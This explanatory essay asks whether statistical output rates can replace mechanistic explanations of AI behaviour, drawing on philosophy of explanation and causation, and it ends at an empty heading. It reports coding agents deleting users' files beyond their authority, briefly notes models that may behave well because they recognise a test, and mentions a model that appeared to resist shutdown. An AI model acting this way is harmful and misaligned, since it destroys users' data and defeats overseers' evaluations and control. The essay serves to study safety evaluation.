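# Can output distributions replace mechanistic explanations of AI behaviour?

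## Two ways to describe what an AI system does

There are two common ways to describe the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For a statistical description, an evaluator runs the system many times and records how often it produces each kind of output. For a causal, internal description, a researcher looks for the parts of the system that produce an output and works out how they do it. Companies that test AI systems before release rely mostly on the statistical description. This practice is called behavioural evaluation, which means judging a model from its inputs and outputs alone. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability aim for the internal description. They look for mechanisms inside neural networks and test them by changing the networks' internal states.

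The choice between the two descriptions matters most for safety. Before releasing a system, a developer has to argue that it will not take some harmful action, or will take it rarely enough. Researchers disagree about whether observed frequencies alone can support that argument, particularly when a system takes thousands of steps between receiving an instruction and taking the action in question.

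### From one token to a whole output

Most of the systems in dispute run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text. Given a piece of text, a language model assigns every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" might get nearly all the probability, with the rest spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (2023) describes this loop as recursive prediction, in which each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens sampled so far.

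Since every draw has a known probability, the model also defines a probability for each complete output. For an input x and an output made of tokens z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, it is the product of the steps:

P(output | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output, either for one input or averaged over a stated range of inputs. Users ordinarily see only one draw from this distribution, because the software generates a single run. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgement, applies the idea to reasoning models, whose output includes a chain of thought, the text the model writes before its answer.

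Parts of a model's output distribution are easy to compute exactly. One pass through the network gives the probability of every possible next token, which anyone with access to the model's numerical outputs can read. The probability of a particular 1,000-token text is also exact, because the model can assign a probability to each token in it and the evaluator can multiply them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this method to measure how likely a model is to produce one fixed sentence of dangerous chemical instructions. They note that the result may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions, since it could give the same help in other words.

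Safety questions nearly always concern such a class of outputs, whose exact probability is impractical to compute. To find the exact probability that a model gives away the instructions in any wording, someone would have to add up the probabilities of all the outputs that do so. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) calls a full specification of the distribution over chains of thought intractable. The usual alternative is to run the model many times and count how often such outputs appear.

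### Risk as an average over inputs

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code on a user's computer. Suppose a coding agent performs one million tasks a day, and people worry that it might delete files without permission. A target event is a harmful behaviour whose probability someone wants to estimate, in this case unauthorised deletion.

Although this agent is imaginary, similar events have been reported. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had investigated a handful of reports of its GPT-5.6 model unexpectedly deleting files (statement reproduced in Willison 2026). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI's position was that this happens extremely rarely but should not happen at all. These are two different standards, and measuring how often deletions happen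 addresses only the first.

The risk on a single task is

p = Eₓ[P(event | x)]

Here x is an input, meaning a task with its instructions, files and permissions. P(event | x) is the probability that the agent deletes files without permission when it gets that task, and Eₓ is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. Both the choice of task and the tokens the software draws can be random, and p reflects both. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that always output the most probable token, so a given input either triggers the event or does not, and the whole probability comes from the choice of input. Jones and colleagues let the model draw tokens at random and measure P(event | x) for each query. They found many queries for which it is small but above zero, including jailbreaks (prompts that try to get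 round a model's refusals) that usually fail but occasionally succeed.

The formula has no value until somebody specifies the inputs. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Let the coding agent do most of its work in a sandbox, an enclosure that keeps its commands away from the rest of the machine, and let the chance of an unauthorised deletion there be 1 in 100 million per task. On the remaining tasks the user has granted full access, and the chance is 1 in 10,000. If 1% of tasks are of the full-access sort, then

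p = 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

which at a million tasks a day means about one deletion a day. If the share of full-access tasks rises to 10%, p rises to about 10⁻⁵ and the deletions to ten a day, although nobody has touched the model. And an evaluator whose tests all ran in the sandbox would arrive at 10⁻⁸, or one deletion in a hundred days. Each figure is correct for its own inputs. "This agent deletes files once in a million tasks" is therefore an unfinished sentence.

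The range and frequency of inputs a model receives in evaluation are its test distribution, and those it receives in use are its deployment distribution. Developers know that the two differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the model, warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test prompts do not represent average traffic. To forecast real use, OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model generate its own final reply to each, and graded the results. It estimated, for example, 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns.

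A small p can still add up. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk over n queries, the probability that at least one of them produces the behaviour, as

1 − (1 − P(event | x₁)) × (1 − P(event | x₂)) × … × (1 − P(event | xₙ))

The chance of at least one deletion on any given day is roughly 64% for the agent with 1% full-access tasks and 1% for the agent that never leaves the sandbox. A developer can sensibly track the expected number of deletions if users can restore their files from a backup, but should focus on the chance of at least one if a single deletion would be a disaster.

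### Distributions, interventions and mechanisms

The contrast between outputs and internals is too coarse, because much causal knowledge about AI systems comes from people who never look inside them. There are three distinct kinds of account.

The plainest description of what an AI system does is its observed output distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one close to the coding-agent example. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the final turn in a simulated environment. An automated monitor then graded the models' actions on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063% of tasks)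 and Sol received 73 (0.135%). At a million tasks a day, Astra's rate would mean about 630 flagged tasks daily, though OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic differs from outside use and that the figures do not directly measure external safety. The comparison shows that Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol on these tasks, but not why.

The next kind of account describes how the output distribution changes when someone changes the input, or some intermediate text, and holds the rest fixed. Such a change is called an intervention. The Astra card also has an example of this, from workplace tests that OpenAI made intentionally adversarial. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases without a confirmation policy, a passage of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, and in 0.0% with one. The overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while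 service disruptions hardly changed (0.8% without the policy, 1.0% with it). The model was the same in both conditions, so the natural reading is that the added text caused the drop in destructive actions, which is a causal finding. The comparison doesn't show what inside the network responds to the policy, or whether a differently worded policy would work as well. Researchers can also intervene midway through a run. Macar, for example, resamples a chain of thought from a chosen sentence onwards to measure how much that sentence affects the outcome.

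Sottiaux's diagnosis of the deleted files belongs with these, though it is weaker because it rests on a handful of investigated reports and not on a controlled comparison. The deletions mostly occurred when users had enabled full access and were running without sandboxing or automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and would then delete the home folder itself. Users can use this to decide which protections to switch on, and engineers can use it to decide which command to guard. But Sottiaux also called the deletion an "honest mistake", which is a claim about what was happening inside the model. A model that had lost track of what $HOME pointed to would issue the same command as a model that had kept track and deleted the folder anyway.

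Separating those two cases by their internal causes requires a mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. For the deleted files, a mechanistic account would identify the internal state that encodes which folder the variable refers to and the components that use this state when the model writes its command. It would also show that changing the state changes the command. Nobody has published such an account of this bug.

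An explanation can thus be causal without being mechanistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening. The confirmation-policy result is causal but fails the first condition. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal activations, meets the first condition but not the second, because on its own it shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Williams and colleagues note that causal knowledge without a mechanism is not always seen as a stopgap, and that some philosophers of neuroscience and psychology defend it as a form of explanation in its own right.

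### Layers, tokens and actions

How hard it is to find a mechanism depends a great deal on the length of its causal chain, a series of events in which each causes the next. Language models have causal chains of three lengths.

The shortest computation runs through the layers of the network within one step. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads a running set of numbers, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into next-token probabilities. Large models have dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred. This computation involves no chance, so the same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

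The tokens within one answer form a longer chain, and chance affects every draw. Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so an early word can change the rest of the answer.

The longest chain runs through the actions within a task. An agent issues a command, the computer returns a result, the result joins the text, and the agent issues another command, perhaps for hours. The chain therefore includes the outside world. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a case from 2026 in which a developer had the coding agent Claude Code run 11 repair jobs on copies of some software. Ten went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live working files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files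 in under two minutes. Most of the steps leading up to the deletion were harmless, and knowledge of the network could not explain it without knowledge of the junctions.

A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens for each of 50 actions performs four million layer computations in a single task. An evaluator who counts file deletions records only whether the files are still there afterwards.

### The case for counting and the case for looking inside

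Distributions appeal to people who rely on them because they leave out the intermediate steps. Deletions harm users of the coding agent, and a count measures deletions directly, however many layers, tokens and actions came before. This approach can also be accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of disallowed content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2.

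People who require mechanistic explanations reply that a count of outputs holds only for inputs like those used to produce it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical test results but compute them in different ways. One may depend on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, or may behave well because it recognises a test. For example, a coding agent that checks where a folder points before emptying it and one that has never encountered a junction (a folder that redirects to another) would both finish the evaluation with no deletions.

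## Deciding whether the safety claim needs prediction, explanation or intervention

Whether a developer has to tell those two agents apart depends on what it wants to claim. If the claim is that fewer than one in a million tasks like those in the evaluation will end in a deletion, counting deletions can settle it, and the two agents are equally good. If the claim also covers computers unlike any in the evaluation, the difference between the agents may determine whether it is true. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about the closely related question of whether giving the probability of an event explains it and, if not, what is missing.

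### When a probability explains an event

Carl Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, held that an explanation shows why people could have expected the event. Where a law has no exceptions, the event follows from the law and the circumstances by deduction. Many laws give only probabilities, and for these Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical model. His example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Let F stand for infections treated with penicillin, G for recovery and i for Jones's case. The explanation has two premises,

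P(G | F) = r, and i is an F

which together support the conclusion "i is a G" with strength r. They do not entail it, since penicillin sometimes fails. Hempel counted such an argument as an explanation only if r is fairly close to 1, though he thought that any exact minimum would be arbitrary.

On this model of explanation, if a coding agent deletes files in one task per million, that rate explains why a given task finished without a deletion. It does not explain why a deletion happened when one does occur, which is what people ask about.

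Hempel also saw that his model can give conflicting answers. If Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, an argument of the same form with equally true premises makes it nearly certain that he will not recover. Hempel's remedy, the requirement of maximal specificity, was roughly that the explainer must place the case in the narrowest class that, on current knowledge, has a different probability. He accepted that whether an argument explains anything then depends on what people know at the time. The same difficulty arises with the imaginary coding agent. Its chance of a deletion is much higher with full access than over all tasks, and it may be close to 1 once the agent has redefined $HOME and written a command to delete that folder.

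Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, objected to the requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. He argued that for a chance process the explanation is the same whatever the outcome, namely that the process is random and follows a certain law. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, supported him with the example of a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black. The same process produces both results, so it would be strange if physics could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black.

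Jeffrey made an exception for events so probable that people can treat them as certain in any decision, and he noticed that this requires an assumption about stakes. If a large enough prize could make any probability above zero worth considering, no such probability would be negligible. He therefore assumed a limit to how valuable a prize can be. A developer who calls a risk negligible assumes a similar limit on losses. That is reasonable if the worst loss is a temporary folder, but much harder to defend if an agent controls a power grid.

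Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, attacked from the other side and argued that high probability is not enough. John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as almost everyone who takes vitamin C does. The argument has Hempel's form, but almost everyone who takes nothing recovers within a week too. Salmon replaced high probability with statistical relevance. Within a class A, a factor C helps to explain why a case is also B only if

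P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The probability of B may be low, and C may even reduce it.

In safety testing, it is easy to credit a safeguard for a result that would have been just as likely without it. Salmon's condition rules this out. Suppose a developer adds a warning to an agent's instructions, and the agent then completes 1,000 tasks without deleting anything. An agent that deletes files once in a million tasks would pass that test 99.9% of the time with no warning. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a confirmation policy is better evidence of the policy's effect than a clean result with the policy alone, because Salmon's condition requires both measurements.

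Mellor still defended the high-probability requirement in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1976, arguing that raising a probability matters only because it helps to make the probability high. On this view, a smoker's cancer is not well explained if its probability is below one half. For safety purposes, Salmon's position is stronger, because nearly every harm that evaluators estimate has a probability far below one half, and engineers still want to know that full access multiplies that probability by 10,000.

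Salmon also wanted an explanation to keep dividing the cases until no relevant division remains. If half the tosses in a series use a two-headed coin and half use a two-tailed one, the probability of heads is 1/2, as for a fair coin, but anyone who knows which coin is in use can predict every toss. Similarly, if one task in a million contains a junction, an agent that always deletes files when it meets a junction has the same average deletion rate as an agent that deletes files at random in one task per million. But only the first agent would be disastrous for a customer whose disks are full of junctions.

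### Screening off, and what it leaves out

A relevant factor may be no more than a symptom. When a barometer falls, a storm becomes much more likely, although the barometer does not cause storms. Salmon handled such cases with an idea he took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Within a class A, a factor D screens off C from B if

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

A sudden fall in the barometer and a widespread drop in air pressure both help predict a storm. Once we know that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast. But someone who has seen only the reading still benefits from learning about the pressure, because the barometer may be faulty. The pressure drop therefore screens off the reading, and by Salmon's rule the reading loses its explanatory value.

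Evaluators can apply the rule to an agent's logs. Suppose that 5% of night-time tasks and 0.5% of daytime tasks run with full access, and that the chance of a deletion is again 1 in 10,000 with full access and 1 in 100 million without. Evaluators will see about 5 deletions per million tasks at night and 0.5 per million by day. Among full-access tasks, however, deletions are equally likely at night and by day, so access screens off the hour. If the company banned night work and users ran the same jobs with the same access the next morning, the ban would not prevent any deletions.

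In 1971 Salmon hoped to deal with such examples without a separate concept of causation, but he later abandoned that hope. Salmon (1978) began with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that could predict everything because it knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. He argued that explanation goes beyond prediction by providing knowledge of the causal mechanisms that produce the regularities.

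He had technical reasons as well. A common cause does not always screen off its effects from each other. In Salmon's example, the balls on a pool table are positioned so that if the eight-ball drops into one corner pocket, the cue ball almost always drops into another, and vice versa. The player's stroke causes both, but even someone who knows about the stroke can learn where one ball went from where the other did. Screening off also does not reveal the direction of causation. D screens off X from B if X causes D and D causes B, but also if D causes both X and B. The frequencies can be identical in the two cases, but an engineer who changes X will change B only in the first.

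Railton likewise thought that a probability explains an event only when it comes with an account of what produces it. In his model, the explainer derives from theory a law that anything of kind F has probability p of becoming G, observes that this thing is an F, deduces that it had probability p of becoming G, and adds whether it did. Railton's example is a uranium-238 nucleus, which lasts 6.5 billion years on average. Quantum theory gives it a tiny chance of emitting an alpha particle in any short interval. If it emits one, the theory has explained the event completely, however improbable it was.

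But Railton restricted the model to processes that are random in themselves. About 99% of patients with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen glands. The other 1% may escape swelling by chance, or they may have some condition that prevents it. In the second case, the 99% figure describes the make-up of the population and doesn't explain why any patient's glands swelled. Read strictly, Railton's restriction rules out language models, because the software that draws their tokens normally uses a deterministic algorithm to imitate chance. Few people would apply it so strictly, and Michael Strevens argues that probabilities can explain the behaviour of deterministic systems too. The distinction is still useful, because a developer would fix a failure that has a small chance of occurring in every task differently from one that a rare trigger always causes.

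### Causes without mechanisms

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the most influential account of causation for people who run experiments. X causes Y, according to Woodward, if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. An intervention has to meet four conditions:

- It causes a change in X.
- It cuts X off from its usual causes, so that X depends on the intervention alone.
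- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by another route.

Turning a barometer's needle by hand satisfies all four conditions but doesn't cause a storm, whereas lowering the air pressure in a laboratory simulator does change the weather.

Everyday data about AI systems violates the last condition most often. If users choose whether to add a confirmation policy, careful users will add it more often, and they also keep their agents in sandboxes. A lower deletion rate among users with the policy would therefore be weak evidence that the policy reduces deletions. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the same tasks with and without the policy.

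Woodward's account doesn't cover what lies between X and Y. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver locate the explanation there in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). Their definition is an earlier version of the one Williams and colleagues adopt, but also requires a mechanism to work regularly from its starting conditions to its end. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include membranes, channels and transmitter molecules, and the activities include opening, diffusing and binding. A good description of a mechanism runs from beginning to end without gaps. In their view, a regularity explains nothing by itself, because the activities sustain it.

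The two camps disagree about how much people learn from a successful experiment. For Woodward, a well-run trial can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure even if nobody knows how. A mechanist can grant that the trial found something causal but will say that "lowers" stands in for activities nobody has identified. Stuart Glennan made the stronger claim in 1996 that, outside fundamental physics, events are causally related only if a mechanism connects them. Because this is a claim about what causation is, it still allows people to know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is.

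In practice the camps have moved closer together. In a 2007 book, Craver used interventions to decide which parts belong to a mechanism: a part belongs if changing it changes the whole system's behaviour, and changing that behaviour changes the part. Experimental results and knowledge of mechanisms still differ in how far they generalise. Woodward stresses that a causal relation can hold under some changes and fail under others. The drug trial shows that the relation held for its patients, but someone who knows how the drug moves through the body can make a better guess about patients with failing kidneys.

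### The medical precedent

People in medicine have argued for years about how much evidence of a mechanism a causal claim needs. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that, to establish a causal claim in the health sciences, researchers normally need evidence both that the effect varies statistically with the cause and that a mechanism links them. A correlation alone may come from a hidden common cause, and a plausible mechanism may be too weak to matter or be cancelled by other mechanisms.

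One case in their favour is childbed fever. In 1846 about 11% of the mothers in the First Clinic of Vienna's maternity hospital died, compared with under 3% in the Second. Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies on their hands, and in 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the First Clinic's death rate was about 1.3%. Many physicians still rejected his conclusion, which fitted no accepted theory of disease, and it became generally accepted only after germ theory supplied a mechanism.

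Critics can draw the opposite lesson from the same story, since doctors who waited for a mechanism let patients die. How scientists came to accept a claim does not settle what evidence they should have required. Alex Broadbent argued in 2011 that insisting on an identified mechanism is a bad method for inferring causes. Aspirin is a clearer case against the thesis. Doctors gave it for pain from 1899 and knew that it worked decades before John Vane discovered, in 1971, that it blocks the production of prostaglandins.

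Defenders of the thesis, including Phyllis Illari, reply that it requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that a clinical trial can itself supply some of this evidence. This reply accounts for the aspirin case, but if a large, well-run trial counts as evidence of a mechanism, the thesis no longer requires anyone to look for one by other means. Applied to AI, this weak version is easily satisfied, because nobody doubts that some computation in the network led to the output. The usual question is whether that computation used the suspected factor, and a controlled change to the factor can often show this without examining the network's internals.

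The thesis is more convincing for cases that trials did not cover. Medical researchers who want to apply a result to patients unlike those in the trial need some reason to think the cause will work the same way in the new patients. AI evaluators are in the same position whenever users do something the test did not include.

### What philosophers of AI have made of this

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue for mechanistic explanations on the grounds that evaluators cannot test every possible input, and so cannot rule out an unpredictable failure on a new one. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label saying "phone" on it. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this error. Researchers who studied the network found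 neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. Anyone who thought of putting labels on fruit could have found the fault without looking inside the model. Knowledge of the neurons helps by showing which of countless possible tests to run and why the fault should extend to labels and objects nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook themselves present the study of mechanisms as a necessary complement to testing.

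Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for explaining a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations, layer by layer. Salmon's statistical relevance does not meet their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires a causal account without unexplained gaps. The definition also restricts the field to the network, which is a serious limit for agents because their actions also depend on the software and tools around it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explanations of a network may reveal little about a system with many calls to the model or many interacting agents.

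Williams and colleagues think the contrast between behaviour and mechanism is misleading. Researchers have to characterise a behaviour before they can look for what produces it, and unusual failures on edge cases can show which of several algorithms a model uses. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and detecting deception in a model may require a different division from controlling its outputs. A safety judgement therefore needs an account of the mechanism detailed enough to support the claim at hand, but not a complete account of the network.

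Buijsman raises a more radical objection in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. He argues that a machine learning model is an abstract mathematical function, which many different computers can run. Because functions, unlike the electrical charges in a chip, don't cause anything, he concludes that explanations of models cannot strictly be causal. He still keeps nearly all of Woodward's framework. He finds that changes to a model's input, training data or internal values can meet all four conditions on interventions once the word "cause" is removed from them. The output still depends on the input, in that a different input would have given a different output.

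The difficulty for Buijsman is establishing the direction of explanation. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence can run both ways. Some tools, for example, start from a desired output and compute the smallest change to the input that would produce it. He bases the direction on the order of execution, because any computer that runs the model must process the input before it can produce the output.

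The choice of description changes very little for the evaluator, who would run the same experiments either way. The harms are also events in the world, such as the deletion of a folder, and these have causes even if the function that the agent's network computes does not. Buijsman's more useful point is that some explanations work by constraint. He cites a theorem that three common definitions of fairness between two groups cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as equal base rates. No sample of outputs could establish this, and proving it does not require studying a network's parts. Permissions are a practical counterpart in safety engineering. If the operating system blocks every delete command, with no gaps, the agent's deletion rate is zero whatever its network computes.

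### Four claims and what each requires

Much of the disagreement between behavioural evaluators and interpretability researchers comes from treating "the system is safe" as one claim, when a developer may mean any of four things by it.

The most modest safety claim is a rate under fixed conditions, such as "this agent deletes files in fewer than one task per million, on this mix of tasks". It requires a representative sample, large enough for the rate in question, and a reliable way of recognising the event, but no knowledge of what causes it. A stable deletion rate is enough to set an insurance premium, just as a barometer is enough to forecast the weather as long as nobody tampers with it.

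Predicting a rate under new conditions requires more than measuring it under old ones, but it doesn't always require a mechanism. If the new tasks are a different mixture of kinds already tested, the developer can reweight the measured rates by the new shares, as with the coding agent's full-access tasks. The result is right only if each measured rate still holds within its kind, which is why Salmon's requirement that classes contain no further relevant divisions matters here. If only a few of the tested full-access tasks involved junctions, but many of the new customers' tasks do, the result will be wrong. If nobody has tested a kind of task, there is no rate to reweight, so the developer needs a reason to believe that the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. A mechanism can provide that reason, and so can a constraint such as a blocked command.

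Some developers claim that they can change the behaviour, for example that "with this policy switched on, the agent stops deleting files". This is a claim about an intervention. It compares P(event | do(C)) with P(event | do(not C)), where do(C), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets C from outside. Logged frequencies give P(event | C), which can differ from P(event | do(C)) when C and the event share causes. A controlled experiment is enough to test the claim, and Woodward is right that it can succeed without anyone looking inside the network. A claim that the change will keep working after a model update, or against a user who tries to defeat it, is again a claim about new conditions.

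Finally, after an incident, people want the reason for one event, which a rate does not provide. An agent with a known tendency to mishandle $HOME may still lose a particular folder because of a faulty disk. Gluck and Gimbel's *An Intervening Cause Counterexample to Railton's DNP Model of Explanation* raises a similar problem for Railton's model, whose premises can all be true of a case in which something else caused the event. The investigator therefore needs the actual sequence of commands and results, and a judgement about what would have happened if one step had been different. Rerunning the task with that step changed can provide evidence, as when researchers vary the instructions to learn why a model appeared to resist being shut down. Because the agent samples its tokens at random, the reruns will often show a changed probability rather than a definite yes or no.

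How much an investigator must examine the network's internals depends on the explanation people want. Logs and a rerun can support "It followed a junction." "It made an honest mistake" is a claim about what the network represented when it wrote the command, and if reruns cannot settle that, the investigator needs evidence from inside the network.

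## Deciding whether a long causal chain can be summarised by a probability

A single agent task can involve millions of computing steps, and a slight difference in an early step may change everything after it. One number may still summarise such a process, because frequencies are often very stable even when nobody can predict the individual steps. In roulette, a slightly harder push sends the ball into a different pocket, so gamblers can't predict a single spin, but the long-run frequencies are stable enough for casinos to profit from them. Mathematicians explained this stability more than a century ago, and their reasoning also shows when to distrust a frequency.

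### Why the wheel stops on red half the time

Philosophers call this reasoning the method of arbitrary functions. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, traces it to Johannes von Kries in 1886 and Henri Poincaré in 1896, and explains it with a wheel that has alternating red and black wedges of equal size. The strength of the spin determines where the wheel stops, so nothing about the wheel itself is random.

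Let x be the number of turns the wheel makes. As x increases, the pointer passes red, then black, then red again, so the values of x at which the pointer lands on red form narrow bands, separated by equally narrow bands for black. Whoever spins the wheel produces some values of x more often than others. If f(x) is the probability density of x, the probability of red is the total area under f over the red bands.

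We can estimate this area without knowing f. As long as f changes little from one band to the next, each red band has almost the same area as the black band beside it, so each colour gets almost half of the total. This is true for nearly any f, which is why the function is called "arbitrary". Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, states as a limit that the probability of red tends to 0.5 as the number of wedges goes to infinity, whatever the details of the spin.

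For a real wheel it helps to know how close to one half the probability must be. Suppose f rises to a single peak of height M and then falls, and each band has width w. In any neighbouring pair, the red and black areas differ by at most w times the change in f across that pair. Over the whole range f climbs by M and falls by M, so all the differences together come to at most 2Mw. Therefore

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ M × w

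A person whose spins vary over about ten turns might have an M of 0.2 per turn. With 40 wedges, each band is 1/40 of a turn wide, so P(red) lies between 49.5% and 50.5% whether the person favours 12 turns or 17. With only two wedges, the bound only places P(red) between 40% and 60%. For a machine that always gives the wheel 12.3 turns, to within a hundredth of a turn, M is at least 50, so the bound no longer restricts P(red) and the machine could land on red every time.

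Poincaré let the motion run longer instead of narrowing the wedges. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) gives the argument in modern form. An object starts at angle Y and rotates at speed X, so after time t its angle is tX + Y, ignoring whole turns. If X and Y have a joint probability density, the distribution of the angle approaches uniform as t grows. For example, an uncertainty in speed of a thousandth of a turn per second becomes an uncertainty in angle of a whole turn after 1,000 seconds. Émile Borel and Maurice Fréchet later extended the result to less smooth densities, and Eberhard Hopf connected it with mixing, in which a cluster of similar starting states spreads over all the states a system can reach. *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), a historical study, ranks the method as Poincaré's most important invention in probability.

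### Microconstancy and its critics

Strevens (2003), in *Bigger than Chaos*, studied this problem in complex systems such as ecosystems and collections of molecules, whose interacting parts often produce simple overall behaviour. The strategy, according to *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, is to combine probabilities for the individual parts into probabilities for the whole. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens uses the term microconstancy for the feature that makes a spun wheel predictable in the long run. A process is microconstant for an outcome if, within any small (but not too small) range of starting conditions, the same proportion, called the strike ratio, leads to that outcome. If red covers a third of the wheel in a regular repeating pattern, the strike ratio for red is 1/3, and any reasonably smooth distribution of spin speeds will give a frequency of red near 1/3.

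Strevens wants a probability to be more than a record of past frequencies. He counts a frequency as law-like only if it would have held up in further trials, or in the same trials under slightly different circumstances. In one of his examples, an urn holds equal numbers of red and white balls, but 10,000 draws happen to give 90% red. The 90% is an accurate record but isn't law-like, because another 500 draws would probably have come out about half red. The mechanics of the wheel explain why its frequencies do meet the test.

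Developers also need frequencies that pass this test, because last month's deletion rate is useful only for predicting behaviour on tasks that nobody has run yet. A fluke as large as the one in the urn is practically impossible in 10,000 real draws. Evaluations more often go wrong because the chosen tasks are unrepresentative.

De Canson denies that the mechanics of a system make its probabilities objective. The method starts with a distribution f over spins, which the wheel itself does not determine. The result is a frequency if f describes how often people spin at each strength, and an expectation if f describes what somebody expects. Strevens agrees that the mechanics are not enough and proposes adding facts about actual frequencies. An evaluator can leave open this dispute about what a probability is, because on either view a claim about the frequency of outputs rests on an assumption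 about inputs.

How weak that assumption can be depends on the outcome. The wheel is microconstant for red but not for "makes more than 15 turns". A single threshold separates the spins that give the second outcome from those that don't, so its frequency depends entirely on who is spinning. Similarly, if the agent deletes files whenever it meets a junction, its deletion rate depends on who its customers are. If deletions come from unlucky token draws instead, the rate on any given task is stable, because the sampling software fixes the odds of each draw.

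### How quickly a starting point stops mattering

All the uncertainty in the wheel comes from the initial push. An agent's run receives fresh randomness with every token, which can remove the effect of the start much faster. Imagine an agent that is either careful or careless at each step and switches from one to the other with probability 0.1. If pₖ is the probability that it is careful after k steps, then

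pₖ₊₁ = 0.9 pₖ + 0.1 (1 − pₖ) = 0.1 + 0.8 pₖ

If one agent starts careful (p₀ = 1) and another starts careless (p₀ = 0), the gap between their probabilities shrinks to 0.8 of its size at every step, because the 0.1 is the same for both. After k steps the gap is 0.8ᵏ, or about 33 percentage points after 5 steps, 11 after 10 and 1 after 20. In the long run both agents are careful half the time.

A probability summarises such a process with almost no loss of information. Knowing exactly how the agent began would not improve a forecast of its state at step 1,000 based on the long-run frequency alone. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott draw on related ideas about complex systems when they doubt that researchers can explain AI in terms of its smallest parts.

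But language models do not have to behave like this chain, whose next state depends only on its present one. A language model computes each token from the text so far, so an instruction in the first line can directly affect the ten-thousandth token. Evaluators have to test whether the influence of a run's start fades, for example by beginning runs differently and comparing how they end.

### What a long chain preserves

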